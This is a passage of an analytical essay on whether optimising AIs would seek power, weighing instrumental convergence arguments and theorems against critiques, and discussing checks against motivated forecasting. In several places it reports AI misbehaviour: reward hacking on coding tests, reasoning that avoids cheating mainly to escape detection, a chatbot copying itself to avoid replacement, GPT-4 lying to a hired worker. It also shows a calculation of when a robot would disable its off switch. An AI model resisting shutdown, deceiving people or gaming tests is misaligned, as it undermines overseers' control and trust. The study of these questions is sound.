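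In one piece of reasoning that thezvi quotes, Gemini 4 Argon rejects a way of cheating because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The thought is easy to follow, but it sounds more like worry about getting caught than an objection to cheating, and those motives would lead to different behaviour if the model were sure that no one was looking. This is also a single passage of written reasoning, and the Google training run shows that such text can leave out what the model is doing.

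### Whether trained AIs have a single objective

The paperclip maximiser has one objective and always picks the policy that best serves it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in 2026 that real models do not pursue one narrow goal. If he is right, there is no single score to rank policies by, so asking which policy scores highest may be the wrong way to predict these models.

The reward hacking tests offer some support for this. A model that optimised only for passing the tests would have little reason to hack less when asked, unless it expected to be caught. Yet the request cut Mythos Preview's hacking rate on coding tasks from 37.5% to 20.0%. Following instructions can't be its only objective either, or the rate would have fallen close to zero. Fable 5.2 is even harder to describe as a maximiser, since it gave up early on problems it could have solved by working longer.

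This evidence comes from systems that people already use, on tasks that take minutes or hours, so it is a weaker guide to a future AI that can run a large project for years. Developers are training models to complete longer tasks, which may favour models that pursue a result more consistently. A model with many goals may also be no easier to predict than a model with one. After satisfying its other goals, it could still put all its remaining resources into a goal that can always use more, like the agent that makes titanium cubes in Yudkowsky and Soares's example.

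An AI system can have many motives without those motives being human. Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that current models' motives would look very strange if people really understood how the models make decisions. He finds some of the private reasoning that researchers have published from OpenAI's models "creepy". He thinks the models probably have some familiar concepts, mixed with drives that nobody would have guessed. If so, human intuition should predict their behaviour well in ordinary situations but occasionally fail without warning.

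### Human-like concepts under strong optimisation

Yudkowsky's side has a reply that does not depend on models being strange today. A model may begin with human-like habits and lose them as training or planning pushes harder on some measure. A simplified version of a common training method shows how. Developers often reward a model for scoring well while penalising it for moving away from how it behaved before. If $P_0(\pi)$ is how often the original model would follow policy $\pi$, and $R(\pi)$ is the reward for it, the ideal result of this training is

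$$P(\pi) \propto P_0(\pi)\, e^{R(\pi)/\beta}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty, and so stronger optimisation. Suppose the original model follows a familiar policy $\pi_1$ 99.9% of the time and a bizarre one, $\pi_2$, 0.1% of the time, and that $\pi_2$ earns one more point of reward.

| $\beta$ | How often the trained model follows the bizarre policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
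| 0.1 | 96% |

Someone who predicts the model by thinking about human writing will almost always be right at the top of the table and almost always wrong at the bottom, even though the model started from the same human data and retains all its concepts. The prediction's accuracy depends on whether the familiar policy also earns the most reward. As in the earlier toy model of correlation, a small difference in score can determine the outcome once selection is strong enough.

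The formula also partly supports Pope and Carlsmith. If the original model would never follow a policy, then $P_0$ is zero and no amount of reward will produce it. Training the original model on human data can therefore rule out some of the strangest policies, or at least make them take very long to find. Real training only approximates this formula, and nobody knows where on the table today's methods belong. They are presumably not at the bottom, because some models trained with them hack a fifth of impossible tasks even after a warning.

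Carlsmith grants that if an AI has long-term goals that are even slightly wrong, and pursues them as hard as possible, the result will be a world of almost no value to humans. He also expects current training to produce motives that are wrong in this way. He argues that instead of such an AI, developers should build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to go rogue. He thinks these can be safe even with quite strange motives, as long as they refuse in the dangerous situations they actually meet. He compares them to image-recognition programs, which make mistakes no person would make but are reliable enough to use.

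This would make prediction easier, because a forecaster would need to know only whether an AI will reject certain actions, not everything it would do with unlimited power. But Carlsmith points out that an AI that wants some result and also refuses to break certain rules may look for the nearest plan the rules don't forbid. Ofria's organisms did something like this when he changed his test. And the stranger an AI's motives are, the harder it is for people to guess where it will think a rule applies. Carlsmith is hopeful mainly about AIs of intermediate ability, which could help with safety research. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs to turn down power when they are smarter than humans and have alien motives, and he wants any period of doing so to be short.

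## Whether the same criticism applies to alarming predictions

The claim that a powerful AI would seize resources is a prediction about what an optimiser will choose, so it has to pass the test that the trading-partner argument failed. Extra matter and energy would help a paperclip maximiser, but that only shows that taking them beats doing nothing. A pessimist who stops there makes the optimist's mistake of not comparing the policy with the other options.

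### Broad categories and specific plans

The usual defence is that "acquire resources" describes a whole category of policies. Let $X$ be all the policies that acquire more resources and $\neg X$ all those that do not. The prediction is right if

$$\max_{\pi \in X} \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] \ >\ \max_{\pi \in \neg X} \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi]$$

The forecaster doesn't need to know which policy in $X$ is best. A critic has to find a policy outside $X$ that beats everything inside it, which is harder than beating a specific plan such as mining with pickaxes. The strategy is convergent if the prediction is right for most objectives. To make "most" more definite, Arbital suggests asking whether the prediction holds for at least 90% of short computer programs that score outcomes. Nobody has done this count, and its proposal requires only an intuitive judgement of how it would come out.

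According to Arbital, an agent would want every joule of energy it could get if, for every plan, there were a slightly better plan that used one more joule. Making paperclips seems to meet this condition. So does keeping a single button pressed, because an AI that was 99.9% sure of success could use another star's energy for fortifications and repairs to become 99.99% sure. An AI that wanted a flourishing civilisation could use the energy to make it a little larger, so wanting more resources is not in itself a sign of hostility.

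The condition fails for an AI with a limited task and a built-in penalty for side effects, though Arbital expects developers would have to create such an AI deliberately. An AI might also leave a joule alone because taking it would use more resources than it was worth.

The defence works for the broad category, but that category includes many harmless policies. Paying for electricity and trading with humans are both ways of acquiring resources. A larger category is also more likely to contain the best policy because of its size alone. In the earlier toy model, where 1,000 policies were equally likely to be best, a category of 10 had a 1% chance of containing the best one. A category of 900 would have a 90% chance, whatever the optimiser wanted.

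The alarming forecast is much narrower than the prediction that an AI will acquire resources. It says that the AI will take so much that people cannot live, and that they will be unable to stop it. This outcome has to be compared with the alternatives of trade, bargaining and leaving the Earth alone. The forecast holds up for a paperclip maximiser that nobody can oppose, since such an AI can always use more matter and loses almost nothing by taking it. For an AI with a different objective or less power, the broad prediction that it will acquire resources does not establish whether it will take that much.

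### An agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow doubts even the broad claim. He points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him with many of his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values his time more and would probably fail. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery by stopping to hoard resources.

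Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are completely unknown, and treats those desires as a random draw. Every complete way the world could go gets a score for how much she wants it. Each score is drawn independently, with the same average, and is as likely to fall above that average as below it. He uses a random draw because judging from a few desires that spring to mind would project human-like desires onto an alien mind. Pessimists are open to the same criticism, because their examples of what an AI might want, such as paperclips and smiles, also came from human minds.

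Gallow proves that Sia is just as likely to prefer option A to option B as the reverse, whatever the two options are. With three or more options, however, some are more likely than others to come out on top. If $\sigma$ is the spread of possible scores for each world, and $P_A(w)$ is the probability that option A leads to world $w$, the spread of possible expected scores for A is

$$\sigma \sqrt{\sum_w P_A(w)^2}$$

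An option certain to produce one world has the full spread $\sigma$, while an option that could produce any of four worlds with equal probability has half that spread. A wider spread makes an option more likely to be either the best or the worst of the group. Sia therefore leans slightly towards options that leave less to chance. In Gallow's example with three options, she chooses them 38%, 33% and 29% of the time.

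He finds two other biases. Sia tends to keep her present desires, and she favours choices that allow more choices later. Suppose she knows in advance which ten prizes she will be shown, sees them one at a time, and must take one. The first is her favourite only one time in ten, so she lets it go the other nine.

A bias towards further choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if she lives, face the same decision again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so a Sia with random desires will usually play.

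A reader of an early draft objected that Gallow's models leave out the relevant actions, those that put an agent in a better position to act later. Suppose there are 1,000 complete plans, each equally likely to be Sia's favourite, and 990 of them begin with improving her technology. If we compare one of those 990 with one of the other ten, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, as Gallow proved. But there is a 99% chance that her favourite plan begins with improving her technology. So even odds between any two plans don't imply even odds for the first step.

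Gallow's own result about further choices supports the same conclusion. But he also argues that the effects of new technology or greater intelligence are hard to foresee, so the bias against leaving things to chance would count against pursuing either. His theorems do not show which bias would be stronger in a realistic case.

The random draw is a strange model of an objective because, under Gallow's assumptions, you can't infer anything about Sia's score for a world with 1,001 paperclips from her score for an otherwise identical world with 1,000. Most recognisable objectives give similar worlds similar scores. Arbital's short programs are more likely to do this, so Arbital and Gallow can disagree about "most objectives" partly because they are counting different things. Neither count describes how training gives an AI its objective, which someone would need to know to predict a particular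 system.

### What the theorems about power prove

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a limited version of the claim that Gallow attacks. Tarsney defines an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and probabilities of outcomes, it can bring about. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with a random objective is more likely to choose the first. If the first offers more in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

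Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so it may be impossible to say which position is more powerful. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to 60%, leaving the others at 20% each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position, because it can avoid that outcome for certain instead of 80% of the time. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, because it has a 60% chance of getting that outcome instead of 50%. Tarsney generalises this case to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown objectives will choose.

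He thinks this matters less if an AI has a good chance of near-absolute power. Being able to bring about almost any outcome is attractive under almost any objective, unless the AI already has excellent prospects or would have to give up a great deal to get that power. Where many rivals compete and seeking power is risky, we can predict much less from the fact that power is useful.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the case for catastrophe requires much more than showing that power is useful. Many agents would have to pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

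Thorstad mainly criticises a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or let itself be shut down. Each room contains several states that the agent can move between, while shutdown is a single state that it can never leave. Turner and colleagues considered different ways of rearranging the agent's rewards among these states. They proved that at least as many rearrangements favour entering a room as favour shutdown, and conjectured that such agents would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

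Thorstad's first objection is that avoiding shutdown is not the same as trying to disempower people. Shutdown avoidance would help explain why a hostile AI was hard to stop, but not why it was hostile. An AI might also keep its options open so that it could save whales.

Next he replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that agents will tend to go there and stay. If they would, developers could make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would recognise that being in Dreamland is much like being shut down, then we can infer little about what it will choose from the number of states.

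Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, whatever it would do if those values were rearranged. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he came close to being one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, without making him more likely to commit any.

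These objections seriously weaken any argument that starts from ignorance of an AI's objective and counts possibilities, but they matter less when the objective is known. For example, a paperclip maximiser would score every state in Dreamland the same as shutdown, because none of them contains paperclips, so it would have no reason to enter.

Thorstad also expects capable AIs to learn decent values fairly well. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that it understood the problem, but a refusal in conversation is weak evidence of how a model would act, because models often take shortcuts even after being warned not to.

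Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments for catastrophic power-seeking do not establish it. This doesn't show that AIs won't seek power, or that Turner and colleagues' mathematics is wrong. He wants people who make these arguments to add assumptions about how AIs are built and trained. Tarsney likewise says he has given no reason to think that real AIs will have anything like random goals. But he adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

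### The charge that fear of AI projects human aggression

Some critics argue that alarming predictions about AI are themselves anthropomorphic. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) wrote that AI disaster stories "project a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argues that natural selection gave humans both the ability to reason and a drive to dominate rivals, but that the two need not go together. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, an extract from a 2018 book, he compares the fear of a robot takeover to worrying that jet planes will seize our cattle because they can outfly eagles. He suggests that designers could just as easily make AIs like the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that willingly barbecue themselves for humans to eat.

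The deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They suggest that if humans had evolved from elephants, we might associate intelligence with cooperation instead. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight for access to mates. They argue that AI has no survival instinct because it never had to evolve one, and that its intelligence can serve whatever goals people give it.

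This is a good objection to anyone who imagines an AI resenting its masters, and it also applies to some arguments from natural selection. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich respond to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who claims that competition between AIs will favour selfish ones. They reply that people choose which AIs to keep and copy, much as breeders choose docile animals, and that breeding need not produce aggression. However, they agree that AIs that reproduced and competed without human supervision could become very dangerous.

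Boudry and Friederich distinguish this from the argument about means, which doesn't require an evolved drive. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made that argument in a public exchange preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. An excerpt on the French site Parlons Futur describes an AI with no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct, whose only desire is to fetch the coffee. LeCun summed up the argument as "a robot can't fetch you coffee if it's dead".

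A small calculation shows when this would lead to trouble. Let $q$ be the chance that someone will switch the robot off before it brings the coffee, and $r$ the chance that it will fail if it tries to disable the switch. If it cares about nothing else, it should disable the switch when

$$1 - r > 1 - q, \quad \text{that is,} \quad r < q$$

With $q$ at 5% and $r$ at 1%, disabling the switch raises the optimiser's chance of success from 95% to 99%. It would leave the switch alone if the risk from tampering ($r$) were greater than the risk of being switched off ($q$). The calculation includes no desire for dominance or fear of death.

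The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a different reply in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). If you ask a person for a cup of coffee, she says, they don't try to accumulate all the world's resources or make sure that nobody can stop them. That is true, but people have many other concerns, and nobody is likely to switch them off before they bring the coffee. Mitchell is also using human behaviour to predict an AI's. That may work for a model trained on human text, but it can't show that a coffee-fetching robot with no other concerns would behave the same way.

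Pinker insists that being smart is different from wanting something, which is also a premise of the argument he rejects. Bostrom says that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal, so he does not expect a superintelligence to be kind by default. The two disagree about whether developers can reliably give an AI the goals they intend. Pinker thinks that ordinary engineering and testing will be enough, and that an AI able to rewire human brains would hardly be stupid enough to misunderstand a request. But an AI could understand the request perfectly and still pursue something else, like the agent that makes titanium cubes.

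### Pessimists who stop searching too early

A person can stop at an alarming explanation as easily as at a pleasing one. Quanta Magazine describes how the historian Yuval Noah Harari told audiences that GPT-4, unable to solve a captcha, hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied about having a vision impairment. But the researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone, said that it already had a TaskRabbit account, and supplied a false name and a credit card. When it lost track of the task, they reminded it that the worker could solve captchas. GPT-4 did invent the impairment, so the episode is evidence that a model may lie to complete a task, but not that GPT-4 came up with the plan. Harari's version closely matched the one OpenAI had published, which also left out the prompts.

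Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop neural networks, told a London audience in 2025 about a chatbot that copied itself to another server when it learned that researchers were going to replace it. He concluded that it really did not want to be shut down. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to pursue its goal "at all cost" and shown it an email that explained how it might copy itself. A listener who knew this would at least consider that the chatbot might have been following instructions.

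Hinton told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it needs to survive to achieve the goals people give it. The experiment only weakly supports this claim because, given its instructions, the chatbot didn't have to work out the method for itself. The instructions don't refute the claim, since Hinton's argument starts from a goal that someone else has assigned.

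The essay, however, concludes that there is no reason to fear AIs that trick or destroy people to avoid shutdown, unless someone tells them to. Better explanations for two famous stories can't justify that conclusion. The essay also relies on the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who thinks an AI would need something like a living body to care about its own existence. But the coffee robot disables its switch without caring about its existence.

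Early stopping can also affect a purely theoretical argument. Naming a policy that beats trade refutes the prediction of trade, but it doesn't show that the AI will choose that policy. Instead of naming a policy, pessimists often argue that very few arrangements of matter contain happy humans, so "humans do not get what they want" covers far more outcomes than "humans flourish". But this is a counting argument, and Thorstad's objection applies. An AI does not choose an arrangement at random, so the count matters only if its objective gives no particular weight to people.

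An alarming answer can also be welcome to the person who gives it, who may have built a career on the forecast or may enjoy being the one who saw the danger. Pinker, writing about people who might misuse robots, adds that disasters are "cheap to play out in the imagination", while the long chain of events needed to bring them about gets less attention. The experiments with months also found that the worst options came to mind slightly more often than middling ones. None of this evidence measures how common early stopping is among people who worry about AI.

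### What a suspect motive can show

Quanta Magazine suggests that AI companies publish frightening stories because they are good advertising. Even if they do, that wouldn't show that a story was false. The evidence against Harari's version is the transcript. Yudkowsky quotes the writer Robert Pirsig's point that a fool saying the Sun is shining doesn't make it dark. LessWrong's *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence* argues more generally that faulty reasoning isn't wrong reliably enough for a person to get the truth by reversing its conclusions.

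A motive does affect how much you can learn from the bare fact that someone believes something. If $H$ is a claim, the odds that it is true after a person asserts it are

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{asserts } H \mid H \text{ true})}{P(\text{asserts } H \mid H \text{ false})}$$

Suppose you begin by thinking that a claim has a 50% chance of being true. With invented figures for three speakers:

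| Speaker | Asserts it if true | Asserts it if false | Chance it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and neutral | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| Inclined to believe it | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Would say it regardless | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The last speaker's assertion leaves your estimate at 50%. An assertion would lower it only if the speaker were more likely to make the claim when it was false than when it was true, and wishful thinking doesn't usually have that effect.

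Discovering that someone has a motive for making a claim can still lower your confidence in it if you had already credited them with independent judgement. *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* gives the example of an archaeologist who claims that Zulus are descended from Australians. The idea is so unusual that she presumably has interesting new evidence. If her religious community turned out to have always believed it, her paper would seem less worth reading. The discovery would remove a reason to believe her, but it would not be evidence that Zulus came from somewhere else.

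Readers can check the steps of a written argument without knowing what its author hoped for, but they can't check the search that produced it nearly as well, because a finished argument seldom mentions the options its author never considered. A diagnosis of anthropomorphic optimism is most useful here, as a reason to give less weight to an author's assurance that no better policy exists and to look for more policies before accepting the conclusion.

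The same criticism applies to alarming forecasts. Just as someone who expects an AI to keep humans as trading partners should look for ways it could do better without them, someone who expects it to seize everything should consider whether its task has an end, what it could lose in a fight, and how little it might give up by leaving the Earth alone.

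## Ways to check a prediction

Someone who predicts that a paperclip maximiser will keep humans as trading partners can check the prediction without first working out why they believe it. Arbital suggests three mental exercises that help with different parts of the error.

### Arbital's three exercises

The simplest check is the lower-bound test. An unopposed AI might make $10^{55}$ paperclips by the most direct policy, converting everything within reach, and the predictor checks whether the pleasing policy could yield more. This helps people who have stopped searching too soon, because it gives them a rival policy to consider. They don't have to invent it, since for a simple objective the direct policy is little more than the objective restated as an instruction.

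Arbital also suggests imagining a mindless time machine that always emits whichever electromagnetic pulses lead to the most paperclips. Nobody can offer this machine a deal, so "Keep us, because we can make paperclips for you" has to become the claim that, of all the pulses the machine could emit, the ones followed by the most paperclips also leave eight billion people free to run their own businesses. The exercise is most useful when people have started defending a pleasing policy against a rival, because it leaves them with nobody to persuade. However, it shows only which outcome the objective favours, not what a weaker AI would do.

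Arbital's remaining suggestion is to study evolutionary biology, where people feel the same temptation to argue for nice results. Studying it could change which policies come to mind. A student can predict what selection will produce and then look up what happened. Wade's beetles are a good exercise because a student would be wrong to predict only restraint or, after reading Yudkowsky's essay, only cannibalism.

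It is uncertain whether the skill would carry over to AI. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) reviewed ways of reducing bias and found mixed results for training. One course in logic improved people's reasoning only when it combined abstract principles with examples. Weather forecasters get clear feedback and predict rain very accurately, but in one study they were more overconfident than university students about general knowledge. *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (2018) found that a workshop on biases lowered developers' estimates of productivity by 26 lines of code an hour. The effect was medium to large, but the workshop seemed to help only developers whom the researchers had first given a high number to think about. None of these studies tested whether learning about natural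 selection improves predictions about AI.

### Setting the rules before the search

A more specific procedure, which would be easier to test, is to write down the objective as a rule for scoring outcomes before listing any policies. This makes it harder to change what "smile" or "truth" means halfway through to suit a favourite policy. Axt and To cite a hiring experiment in which gender bias disappeared when evaluators committed to their criteria beforehand. But findings about bias in hiring do not always replicate. Uhlmann and Cohen reported in 2007 that feeling objective led men with stereotyped beliefs to favour male applicants. *Effects of self-perceived objectivity on hiring decisions* reports that a repeat of the experiment with male students in Japan found no significant effects.

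A predictor can also decide in advance to search for an hour, whatever turns up in the first five minutes. Fixing the length removes the decision about when to stop, so the predictor doesn't have to rely on the signs of motivated stopping to notice a bad one. If Chen and Heese had required everyone to draw 100 balls, a welcome first ball could not have ended anyone's search.

How long is long enough depends on how common the better rivals are. Suppose a share $f$ of the policies someone might think of would beat the pleasing one, and each idea is an independent draw. The chance that $n$ ideas include at least one better rival is

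$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

In the earlier toy model, about 9% of policies beat the best pleasing one. At that rate, ten ideas would include at least one better policy 61% of the time, and thirty would include one 94% of the time. If only one policy in a thousand is better, thirty ideas would include one just 3% of the time. These figures are probably too high, because one person's ideas tend to resemble each other.

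That is a good reason to ask someone else for rival policies, preferably someone who doesn't care which policy wins. Few people are indifferent when a policy involves human extinction, but an organiser can still state the objective and ask for the highest-scoring policy without revealing which one the forecaster prefers. Replacing an appealing word with a more neutral one may also help. In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares use an AI that loves symmetry as their main example because symmetry is more neutral than art.

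Indifferent people may not search for long either. Chen and Heese's participants without a personal stake drew a median of five balls, though drawing was free. Paying people to be accurate may not solve this. Axt and To consider the evidence for financial incentives weak, and in *Reducing the causal illusion*, rewards did not seem to stop people from overestimating how well a treatment worked. People seem to search more thoroughly when they expect to have to explain how they made a decision. In one experiment, groups who expected to write a letter about how they had chosen a job applicant considered more of the applicants' characteristics. A forecaster could similarly publish the policies they considered and rejected.

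### Arguing the opposite case

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports the best-known experiments on this method. They studied how people judge new evidence on social issues and test their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers either told participants to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. In both experiments, this corrected the bias more than telling participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

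Axt and To describe a prompt that asks people whether they would have rated a study as highly if it had reached the opposite conclusion. Someone predicting what a paperclip maximiser would choose could ask themselves whether they would accept "it would produce some paperclips" as a reason to expect a policy they found horrible.

Later studies often report the size of such effects as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores:

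$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, gave 366 people false information suggesting that firefighters who take risks do better at their jobs, and then retracted it. Afterwards, 251 of them still leaned towards the false claim. These are their average opinions on a seven-point scale, where a higher number means more belief in the claim:

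| What participants did next | Before the false information | After the retraction | At the end | $d$, compared with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.06 | 5.27 | 5.25 | – |
| Read about the bias | 3.97 | 5.32 | 4.73 | 0.44 |
| Wrote their own counter-arguments | 4.01 | 5.33 | 4.78 | 0.43 |
| Read counter-arguments | 3.99 | 5.40 | 3.87 | 1.36 |

Reading someone else's arguments had about three times the effect of writing one's own, perhaps because some people struggled to think of any or didn't try. This supports asking other people for rivals. But the result may show only that the text was persuasive, since a one-sided text could also move people away from a correct opinion. The participants also probably had no strong feelings about firefighters, and the treatment came shortly after the false information. A belief about humanity's survival might be much harder to change.

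The effects can also be small. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, among people who had seen a high number, considering the opposite lowered their stated likelihood of using a supplier again from 74% to 68% ($d$ of about 0.3), but did not clearly change their ratings of its service. The drop in likelihood is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which is a lenient standard.

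Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found that trying harder can make things worse. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Most of them also learned who had won, with some told it was the British and others told it was the Gurkhas. They then estimated what chance they would have given that side without knowing the result. Students who hadn't heard a result gave either side an average chance of 48%. The others gave these estimates:

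| Ways the other side could have won that students had to list | Average chance given to the winner |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| Two | 54% |
| Ten | 68% |

The students found it hard to list ten ways and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the other side had never had much chance. A follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, found the same effect when people had to list twelve ways a football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have gone differently. But if they blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge, the bias tended to shrink instead.

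If someone tries to list ten ways a superintelligence could do better than trade and gets stuck after four, the difficulty may make them *more* confident that it will trade. It might be better to ask five people for two ideas each, and to warn them that the task is hard because the AI would be more capable than they are.

Axt and To describe a study in which considering an alternative had no effect when people found it implausible. A predictor who thinks molecular smiley faces are ridiculous may learn nothing from considering them. Considering alternatives may also work partly by making people less certain, so that they give a middling answer. If the pleasing policy has almost no chance of being best, a forecaster whose confidence in it falls from 90% to 50% is still badly wrong. The forecaster still has to compare how the policies would score.

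### Would a truth-seeking AI preserve humanity?

In July 2023, soon after announcing his company xAI, Elon Musk said the safest AI to build would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). Scott Alexander quotes his reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Musk expected such an AI to be pro-humanity because a universe with humanity is more interesting than one without, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming an AI with morality, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

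The comparison with Mars suggests that an AI would learn more from an inhabited planet than from a lifeless one. But the prediction holds only if keeping humans free and flourishing is better for the AI than anything else it could do with them or with the Earth.

The first check is to write the objective down, which is difficult because "truth-seeking" could mean many things. These are four possibilities, with a rival policy for each, mostly adapted from Alexander and from Yudkowsky and Soares:

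| What the AI scores | What humans would contribute | A rival that seems to score higher |
|---|---|---|
| The number of true statements it knows | A slow supply of statements | Fill the Earth with computers that do sums |
| The share of facts about the solar system that it knows | Behaviour that is hard to predict, which lowers the share | Empty the solar system, leaving nothing unknown |
| The complexity of what it observes | More complexity than moon rocks | Replace humans with random noise |
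| How well it understands humans | Nearly all the evidence, at first | Dissect a few thousand people, then run simulations |

The comparison is especially one-sided for an AI that counts true statements. A human body uses about 100 joules a second, so a person who stated a new truth every second would use about 100 joules per statement. With the same energy, an ordinary computer chip can do roughly 100 billion additions, each of which yields a true statement.

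An AI's idea of what is interesting might not match ours, so it may not help to object that sums are dull and Musk meant interesting truths. Alexander imagines an AI that finds the way fingerprints form to be the most complex thing about people, and so grows a trillion fingers in vats. Interest can also run out. He says scientists have occasionally kept colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, then gone back to less pleasant experiments once they knew.

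The objective most favourable to Musk's claim is probably understanding humans. Let $K_{\text{free}}$ be what the AI could still learn from people living freely, $K_{\text{copy}}$ what it could learn from scans and simulations of them, and $K_{\text{matter}}$ what else it could learn by using the Earth's matter and energy differently. Leaving people free beats replacing them only if

$$K_{\text{free}} > K_{\text{copy}} + K_{\text{matter}}$$

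This could well be true at first, when the AI knows little about people and cannot simulate them. As its knowledge and technology improve, the left side will tend to fall and the right side to rise. Even while the condition holds, the argument also requires that free people teach the AI more than captive ones would. That is doubtful, because finding causes usually requires an experimenter to control what happens. Alexander suggests that an AI interested in both flourishing and suffering might make half of humanity suffer as a control group.

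In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the truth-seeking plan. They think people hear an attractive slogan and assume its consequences would be attractive too. They recommend choosing any concrete measure of truth-seeking and asking whether humans would maximise it, and they expect that humans wouldn't come close. Even an AI that wanted the sort of truths people tend to express would have better ways to get them than keeping people to talk. They compare the idea to the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep humans as a source of heat and electricity although more efficient sources exist.

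This reply works against all four measures in the table, at least for an AI that can replace people. These examples can't prove that it works against every possible measure, but they put the burden on supporters of the plan to name one it doesn't work against.

Alexander also predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporise the originals and run simulations, then eventually take the Earth apart to build a huge particle accelerator. His prediction is very specific and he presents it partly as a joke, but Musk's could be wrong even if Alexander's is too.

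Musk's claim could still succeed in some circumstances:

- The AI might care directly about the people now alive. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this could work, but the concern for people would then be what saved them.
- It might value only what real people freely choose to do, count copies as worthless and never lose interest. It would also have to value this more than whatever else it could learn from the same resources.
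- It might be unable to simulate people accurately, or might need human researchers. This would protect people only until its technology improved.
- It might have learned a human kind of curiosity, with limits attached. An anthropologist can be fascinated by a village without wanting to dissect the villagers.

The last possibility is the most plausible for a model trained on human writing, and it fits Carlsmith's argument that such models' motives are built from human concepts. But an AI that respected those limits would not be *maximally* curious, and evidence for the limits would have to come from its training and behaviour rather than from how interesting humans are.

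Musk may no longer hold the same hope. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, thezvi, a hostile critic, interprets Musk's recent remarks as showing little concern about whether humans survive, as long as AIs are conscious and intelligent. This interpretation doesn't affect whether the 2023 argument was sound.

### Where the checks fail

Comparing policies is difficult when nobody knows the objective. Alexander's other criticism of Musk's plan is that developers can't reliably give an AI the goal they intend. They might reward it for acting curious until it uncovers lost Mayan cities and sends probes to Neptune's moons. It would pass every test of curiosity but might have learned to value complete knowledge of the solar system, which would be easiest to achieve if the solar system were empty.

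A forecaster can then write down several possible objectives instead of one. If $q_i$ is the chance that the AI has objective $i$, and $p_i$ is the chance that people would flourish under it, the overall chance is

$$P = \sum_i q_i\, p_i$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 70% chance the AI is purely curious and a 30% chance it also cares about people. People have a 2% chance of flourishing in the first case and an 80% chance in the second. Their overall chance is then about 25%, and nearly all of it comes from the second case. Someone using these figures would gain much more from studying how training shapes an AI's motives than from debating how interesting humans are. But the calculation gives false confidence if the list of possible objectives leaves out the AI's real one.

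The checks are also less informative when humans can't imagine the best policy. Finding a better policy than the predicted one still refutes the prediction, but failing to find one only weakly supports it.

A check may also fail because the person doing it shares the forecaster's hopes. If both want humanity to survive, they may overlook the same harmful policies and then take their agreement as confirmation. They may instead overlook harmless ones if both have built careers on warning about AI. Asking people from both groups for rival predictions would help, though they could all still miss policies that humans find hard to imagine.

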